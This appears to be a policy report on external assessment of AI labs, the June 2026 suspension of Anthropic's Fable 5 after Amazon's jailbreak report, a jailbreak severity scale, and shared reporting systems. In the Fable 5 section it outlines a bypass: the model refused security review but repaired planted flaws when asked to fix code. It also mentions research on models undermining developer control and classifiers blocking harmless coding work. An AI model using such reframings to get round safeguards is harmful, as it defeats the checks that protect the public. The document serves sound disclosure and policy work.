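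In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

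METR could still publish a conclusion that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned of the disagreement but could not examine all the evidence.

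A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, which was commercially sensitive. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The letter does not mention letting members or an adviser read the material in confidence, which would have addressed much of the concern about competitors.

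### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each has its own subject and access, and OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and will publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. This protection is useful, but embarrassing evidence is often also confidential, so OpenAI could still have a permitted reason to remove it.

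Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule prevents assessors from publishing rumors as fact, but it also means that an employee with a serious concern cannot get it into a report just by telling an assessor.

Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI was due to start in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI had to approve the staff taking part. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will use AEF-1 to document the conditions under which it worked.

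The labs' powers over publication differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Can the lab block publication? | What can it remove? | Timing | What can testers say about the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pre-release testers, 2025 (OpenAI) | Yes, by refusing written approval | Confidential information, including answers from unreleased models | No publication until OpenAI approves | The contract terms are confidential |
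| METR at Anthropic, 2026 (METR) | No | Any non-public information | The first report appeared a week after the work ended | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether the findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 (Mowshowitz) | Not because a finding is unfavorable | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | OpenAI can request a delay | How redactions and refusals to confirm information affect the conclusions |
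| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 (Transluce) | Only results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI sees the report first and can request a delay | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The 2026 terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, because a company that can only redact has to leave a visible gap, and the tester can tell readers how much the gap matters. If a company can refuse approval, readers may never learn that anything was withheld.

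Critics mostly objected to the access OpenAI gave. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

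### Is a tester inside the company still independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the AI newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check. Gyges's main objections are that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR had disclosed the social ties itself, and it works in a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

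Gyges wrote in September, before METR's November reports. METR's public disagreement about the warning threshold shows that it can contradict the company that gives it access. But METR cannot make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic decides whether to give it access again, which puts pressure on METR even if it declines payment.

Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent audit.

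Redaction is also a bigger problem for embedded work than for most jailbreak research. Another tester can check a jailbreak of a public model by running the prompt, and both companies did check AISI's attack. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat METR's analysis of internal records. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. METR's right to describe the missing evidence helps readers judge how much they are being asked to take on trust, but it doesn't remove the need for trust.

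A second reader with access to the full report would reduce that problem. Transluce's agreement provides one by sending the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Transluce calls the committee independent, but the committee belongs to a foundation with a large stake in OpenAI. A government institute such as AISI would be a more convincing reader, since it already handles dangerous information and works with both companies.

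For research on safeguards, working inside a company is worth its restrictions mainly when the tester needs training records, internal monitoring systems or a model that nobody else can use. AISI broke two of the strongest public safeguards without working inside either company, although it needed accounts that the companies would not ban. Testers with this kind of access can publish an attack on a released model and leave out the dangerous parts. Transluce plans to continue its fully public research during the pilot, so it should have something to publish even if OpenAI later withdraws its access.

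## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading model. The report came from Amazon researchers, and Amazon first told Anthropic, the model's developer. Amazon's chief executive then mentioned the finding to officials, and about a day later Anthropic shut the model down for everyone.

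Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, so Anthropic sold it to the general public.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected. But Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington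 Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

Amazon's researchers tested the new safeguards that week, found a jailbreak, and promptly told Anthropic. The date of that warning is not public, but Anthropic could have had at most about two days' notice before Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the government.

On Thursday, June 11, Jassy brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

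The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

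Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use online.

By Sunday, June 14, senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging future jailbreaks. The government let some US organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1 after an absence of nearly three weeks.

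### Amazon as tester, investor and supplier

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. It also resold Anthropic's models to its cloud customers and was one of the first 12 members of Glasswing. Both companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing jailbreaks, so Amazon had an established way to warn Anthropic privately. It is unclear whether Amazon used it.

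As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little to gain from a shutdown. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary published after the model's return, gives the administration some benefit of the doubt because the urgent warning came from a company that, if anything, had reason to favor Anthropic. Amazon's stake makes it more likely that the company was sincere, but doesn't show whether it judged the danger correctly. The commentary also faults Amazon's security team for taking such a weak example to the White House.

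Amazon also had other interests, since it develops competing models and has many government customers, who would expect to hear about a serious risk. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it does not discuss those conversations. Nobody outside the company knows whether Jassy expected the government to act as it did.

### What the researchers had found

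Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who has criticized NDAs, read Amazon's report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to examine the code for security problems, but it repaired the flaws when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

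Moussouris did not consider this a bypass of the safeguards. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she argued that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at repairing software. Her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, so she has a professional interest in good tools for defenders. But she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

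The administration thought the finding was far more serious. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which also reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, called the source a highly credible partner of both sides without naming Amazon, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He argued that Anthropic could hardly dismiss a way to access Mythos's hacking abilities when it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government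 warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)).

A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Amodei called officials three times to argue that the technique did not amount to a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence. That complaint is only partly convincing, because Anthropic had already reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

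Anthropic later tested the claim that the jailbreak unlocked abilities other models lacked. It found that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest and cheapest model.

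Anthropic had a lot to lose, because investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to go public. But other researchers with access to the report could repeat Anthropic's comparison, and Moussouris had reached a similar conclusion before the test results came out. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals also signed an open letter against the order. Most had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Amazon found.

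The published evidence therefore favors Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers produced, but it is less conclusive about what the same technique could have produced. Known and planted flaws are probably easier to find than the ones that worried the government, and a weaker model's success on easy code is little evidence of how it would do on hard code. If the technique had let Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model could, the government would have had a much better case. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement does not describe a test on harder code. The other five companies' findings might settle the question, but neither Axios nor Fox Business named the companies or described their evidence.

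The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Sacks denied that earlier disputes with the company played a part. The government also had reason to know that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Britain's AISI had found a jailbreak within hours and that Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's documentation.

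### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that targets the behavior described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

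Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a small jailbreak might get a request through the margin without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the new classifier blocks still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

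Moussouris had predicted this result. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other US developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar orders.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws. An attacker can therefore do almost everything that Amazon demonstrated. The classifier may still protect against harder uses of the technique, but according to Anthropic, nobody had shown that those were possible.

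According to press accounts, officials at one point wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think this is impossible, and Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The government eventually accepted a fix for one bypass technique and promises about future cases.

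### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

During the dispute, there was no agreed way for companies to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to step in. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July, it published a first version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

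The scale has five levels, which are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low severity), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
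| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attack takes | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

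Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease if its output impressed an expert hacker but only an expert prompter could get it. If most of the answers are wrong and only an expert hacker can pick out the good ones, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the reviewers rate it CJS-0 and stop there. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness.

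According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic also gave example ratings: CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 for help with a common database attack that appears in ordinary tutorials.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software, in December 2021, when the flaw became public and no other tool could find it. The capability gain would be very large, but if the jailbreak found only that flaw, it would score zero for breadth, and the total score might understate the danger. Reviewers could then raise the level, as far as Critical if necessary, because the model had found a new flaw in software used worldwide.

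Suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing. The jailbreak scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time. The model's answer is the same in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

This is a sensible way to measure risk, but it means a rating can go out of date. It will often fall as other tools catch up, and it can rise if the technique leaks or still works on a more capable model. Developers would therefore need to re-rate old jailbreaks whenever they release a new model.

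### Who decides what attackers can already do?

The zero rule gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the tools for comparison. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0. The government had just shut down Anthropic's product, and Anthropic was proposing a scale on which the reason for the shutdown would count as merely informational. The rule may still be right, but a developer has an obvious interest in finding another tool that can do the same thing.

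The draft compares a jailbreak with "widely available" tools, including other companies' models. Companies could dispute whether a competing model counts if it finds the same flaw only after many attempts, or only for approved customers. A developer that releases a powerful model with weak safeguards could also lower the severity, under the draft, of jailbreaks in other companies' models. Each company could then cite the others' models to argue that its own jailbreak added nothing, even though attackers as a group had become more capable.

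Reviewers can also confuse what a finder demonstrated with what the technique makes possible. An independent researcher may test a jailbreak on harmless or well-known flaws to avoid creating something dangerous. If reviewers judge only those results, careful finders will get low ratings. Reviewers should test the technique on harder problems before giving it a zero. Under the draft, a zero ends the scoring, but it is unclear whether reviewers can raise the level afterward.

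The discoverability axis gives a jailbreak a lower score if a trusted finder keeps it secret, and a full score once it is public. This reflects the immediate danger, but it could also mean a company responds more slowly to a discreet finder than to one who posts on social media. The lower score also assumes that nobody else has found the same jailbreak, an assumption Rauch criticized in software disclosure in 1999.

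Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) adds that the draft scale ignores where people use a model. The same jailbreak matters much more if the model controls a company's live systems than if it answers customers' questions. The article compares the draft scale with CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. US agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, but the government has replaced that system because the scores did not show whether attackers were using a flaw.

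The article also warns that a scale run by the companies it applies to will lack credibility. It favors a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own scale for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern is reasonable regardless of this affiliation.

CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. Its four criteria overlap with Anthropic's but also cover whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. This matters for hacking because a serious attack may take dozens of steps, and a jailbreak that works once may fail partway through. Government testing would reduce the companies' conflict of interest, but the government was in a dispute with Anthropic in June, so an independent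 body would still need to be able to check the government's ratings.

The scale has spread beyond Anthropic since July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system with similar criteria, which Ferreira also compares to CVSS. The proposal seems to continue the work that Anthropic began with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which belong to the Forum. An industry association has broader support than a single company, but its members would still be rating flaws in their own products.

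### A reporting program without an NDA

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it opened a HackerOne program where outsiders can submit potential Fable 5 jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, for Anthropic to review. The company is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will start work on temporary defenses as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

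Finders do not sign an NDA and are not paid. They can tell other affected developers about a jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic.

Permission to warn other developers is particularly useful for a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported. If eight other models could produce the same result, their developers might also have wanted to know. The NDA for Anthropic's biology bounty would have required the finder to leave those warnings to Anthropic.

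The lack of payment will deter some people, since a serious jailbreak can take weeks to develop. It may not matter much to companies and salaried researchers, who can afford to report for free. An agreement on timing is also weaker than a fixed deadline, because a company that is slow to repair a flaw can keep asking for more time.

The program would probably not have prevented the June crisis. Amazon had already reached Anthropic, and the trouble began when the government heard about the jailbreak before officials and the two companies had agreed on how serious it was. The program is more useful to independent finders, who often get no reply to their reports.

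### What finders learned about telling governments

Jassy told Bessent about a risk that he thought all leading models shared. About a day later, the government responded by restricting two models from one company. A finder who goes to a government, unlike one who sets a disclosure deadline, has little control over what happens next, and the result may be far more drastic than a patch.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can still reduce the chance of a misunderstanding. Anthropic said officials initially gave it no details, and the accounts of June 11 and 12 in Axios and Fortune mention no government test of the jailbreak before the order. A written report to a technical body such as CAISI would be safer than a phone call between executives and cabinet members. The finder should include enough detail for testers to reproduce the result and state whether weaker models can do the same.

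Few people who find jailbreaks have the access that Jassy had. For everyone else, CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to set up a permanent process for receiving reports, judging their severity and sharing information within the government. That would give unknown researchers a place to report their findings. But the agencies would also authorize public disclosure, which could add a second embargo to the developer's. Some researchers may also be unwilling to send a working jailbreak to the NSA, which carries out its own hacking operations.

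According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris, the outside reviewer Anthropic consulted, as a "radical Democrat." The source suggested that consulting her had made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether a weaker model can find the same flaw, but companies and the government would do better to agree on several acceptable reviewers before the next dispute.

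People who report a jailbreak only to Anthropic may now be informing the government as well. On June 30, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of "significant" jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its new safeguards for the government to test. It will also give officials its threat reports before publication and take part in a new federal vulnerability clearinghouse. Before releasing models with important new national security abilities, it will give selected agencies early access to the models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them.

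These promises could prevent a repeat of June, when officials heard about the jailbreak from an investor. But Anthropic has not defined "significant" or set a deadline for notifying anyone. The severity scale could supply a definition, such as any jailbreak rated High or above. Anthropic would still do the rating, so a jailbreak it considered trivial might again reach the government through someone else.

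In some cases a finder should go to the government at once, such as when criminals are already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals or power grids. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary that calls the Amazon affair stupid and denies that there was any jailbreak, still argues that the White House needs the power to take a dangerous model offline. In less urgent cases, the developer should first have a reasonable chance to reproduce and assess the problem, and two days is very little time for that.

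The order may also have made some people who find jailbreaks more reluctant to speak publicly. Pliny, who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 (Anthropic disputed this), withheld a new technique in July, partly for fear of further bans. Such a delay gives developers time to respond. But if people also stop telling governments what they find because they fear an overreaction, officials will hear about fewer dangerous jailbreaks, and most of the reports they do get will come from large companies with their own interests.

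## Shared reporting systems and the case for a clearing house

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, after working out which form or address each one uses. On July 1, 2026, a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source website where the finder fills in one form and chooses which organizations receive it. Longpre and Appel had called for shared reporting systems in March 2025, and Longpre became one of FLARE-AI's lead developers. FLARE-AI only prepares reports and passes them on. Other people want a clearing house, a central body that would also judge how serious a jailbreak is, set the embargo and pay the finder.

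### Twelve ways to report a flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and databases of AI failures. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine had a way to make flaws public, and eight had a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organizations. Only CERT/CC's system did all three and took reports about any company's products. Anthropic's form for security flaws also did all three, but only for Anthropic's own systems.

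Developers may share reports less often in practice than these counts suggest. Three of the eight systems that coordinate belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same flaw.

The forms also vary greatly in length. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one run by MITRE, a nonprofit that tracks attacks on AI systems, has 53. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although organizations that receive reports said they need this information to decide which reports to handle first.

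Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, CERT/CC and HackerOne. Some were security researchers, who tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. These researchers wanted a short form so that people would not give up, while the organizations that receive reports wanted more detail.

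Twelve of the 49 experts consulted came from universities that also employ the paper's authors, so the consultation was less independent than it may appear. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers do not appear on the list. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke mainly to North American and European organizations, and they have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

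### How one report would reach three labs

Suppose a graduate student finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three labs. She answers three yes-or-no questions on the form, saying that the flaw has not caused harm, that someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. If she had answered yes to the third question, the site would have refused the report and told her which authorities to contact. Her first two answers make this a vulnerability report, so she gets questions about how an attacker might use the flaw.

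Someone reporting a jailbreak has to complete six fields, including the affected systems, a description and the kind of harm the flaw could do. The full form has up to 30 fields. The optional ones may save developers a lot of time, since developers said they need to know the exact version of the model and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product. The person can also explain how to reproduce the jailbreak and say when they plan to publish.

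In the last of the eight steps, she downloads the report as a file that other organizations' software can read. By default the site keeps no copy, so she could stop there and send the file herself. If she wants the site to send it, she chooses recipients from a list on which the three labs, CERT/CC and some databases may already be ticked. She should check that list, because some of the databases are public. The site is designed to send only public information to databases and the technical details to developers, but it would be safer to leave the databases out until the labs have responded.

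Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles reports of AI security flaws. Each report enters VINCE, the platform the center already uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. CERT/CC's experts review it with an AI Security Incident Response Team at the same institute. If they think the report warrants disclosure, they arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that build products on the models.

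This review could identify affected labs that the student missed, because she tested only three labs' models and CERT/CC can ask whether others have the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team and co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper, points out that someone who finds a problem in one model usually isn't checking every vendor's models. CERT/CC can also publish a vulnerability note and assign a CVE ID, the standard public number for a software flaw, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same problem.

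CERT/CC's 45-day rule would also give the student a publication date. FLARE-AI does not set one, so without CERT/CC she would have to negotiate a date with three labs or choose one herself. She would not get paid through FLARE-AI either. If she had found the jailbreak in Anthropic's or OpenAI's biology bounty, using FLARE-AI to warn the other two labs might break her NDA.

In July much of this did not work yet. Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and said that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it. The student would have had to send the file to any other recipient herself. The launch post did not name the organizations that had agreed, and a company that advised on the design had not necessarily agreed to accept reports. Carnegie Mellon University lists VINCE among the connected systems. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage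 and dependent on labs choosing to engage. Its developers do not seem to have announced full delivery by early December 2026.

### What a clearing house would add

Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step toward an independent organization with much wider duties. This organization would accept jailbreaks of released models year-round, after checking each finder's identity. It would grade every report by one public standard, written with input from all leading labs. Outside specialists would check the most dangerous answers. The organization would then tell all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

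When the embargo ended, the organization would help the finder publish and would pay a bounty funded by the labs. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long the repairs took, none of which outsiders currently know.

The identity checks would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, but they would also exclude people who will not give their names, and some of the best-known jailbreakers are anonymous. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports. A clearing house could do the same and require identification only from people who want to be paid or to see other finders' work.

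Funding could also compromise the grading. If the labs pay the bounties, the grader decides how much its own funders owe and how bad their safeguards look. A fixed annual contribution from each lab would help, because a lab would then save no money by getting a report downgraded.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite other proposals that cover parts of the same work, from organizations including the Frontier Model Forum, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and SecureBio. They suggest that the grading standard should draw on a SecureBio test set. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides biology prompts into those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and harmless ones it should always answer. SecureBio has used the set to test 52 models from 10 developers.

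BioTIER would help a grader decide whether a model should have refused a question, but the grader would still need a biologist to judge how much an answer would help someone make a weapon. That judgment is getting harder to avoid. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that models are becoming useful for more of the steps involved in biological misuse, including solving laboratory problems.

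The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that testers publish the research question, the general method and usually the main findings, but share detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat only within trusted networks. It makes an exception for findings that confirm an exploitable weakness, which may be too sensitive to publish even in outline. The guidelines are for planned safety tests, but a clearing house could divide information in a similar way when an embargo ends. It would need to apply the exception sparingly, since almost every successful jailbreak confirms an exploitable weakness.

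CNAS would put the government at the center, with CAISI and the NSA receiving and testing reports. An article in War on the Rocks argues for a center to combine information about AI threats, and finds that many recent proposals favor stronger channels between government and industry. The idea of a clearing house predates the Fable 5 crisis. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed one that would receive evidence that a model had acquired dangerous abilities and share it among developers, US agencies and other companies.

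A clearing house for jailbreak reports could help people outside the AI industry prepare. If a jailbroken model can help someone get a dangerous DNA order past a screening program, the companies that sell DNA need to know, and they can act even if the lab never repairs the model. DNA sellers already have some experience of coordinating. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) says that different screening programs tend to share the same weaknesses, partly because they rely on the same public data. A consortium founded in 2024 has made coordinating the response to those weaknesses one of its main tasks. Jailbreaks raise a similar problem, and the consortium's example suggests that an industry can at least set up a shared body before a government requires one.

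| System | Who runs it | What it takes in | Who hears first | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues) | A group of mostly university researchers | Any AI flaw or incident | The organizations the finder chooses | Whatever the finder or a recipient publishes |
| Proposed clearing house (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | An independent organization | Jailbreaks of released models | All affected labs and relevant government bodies | General findings after an embargo, and statistics |
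| Proposed federal process (CNAS) | CAISI and the NSA | Jailbreaks | Federal agencies | What the agencies authorize |
| Existing sharing agreement (Frontier Model Forum) | An industry association | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous abilities | Member companies | Occasional general summaries |
| Gold Eagle (White House) | Treasury and other federal agencies | Software vulnerabilities | Federal agencies and their partners | No stated publication rule |

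### The federal clearing house

The last system in the table comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the government restricted Fable 5. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and any companies that wanted to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help distribute patches.

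The order does not mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the software flaw clearly belongs in the clearing house, but the jailbreak probably does not. Officials could interpret the wording more broadly, since Anthropic has promised both to join the clearing house and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Carnegie Mellon University suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could send reports to the clearing house. CERT/CC would be well placed to separate software flaws from jailbreaks, because it already handles both.

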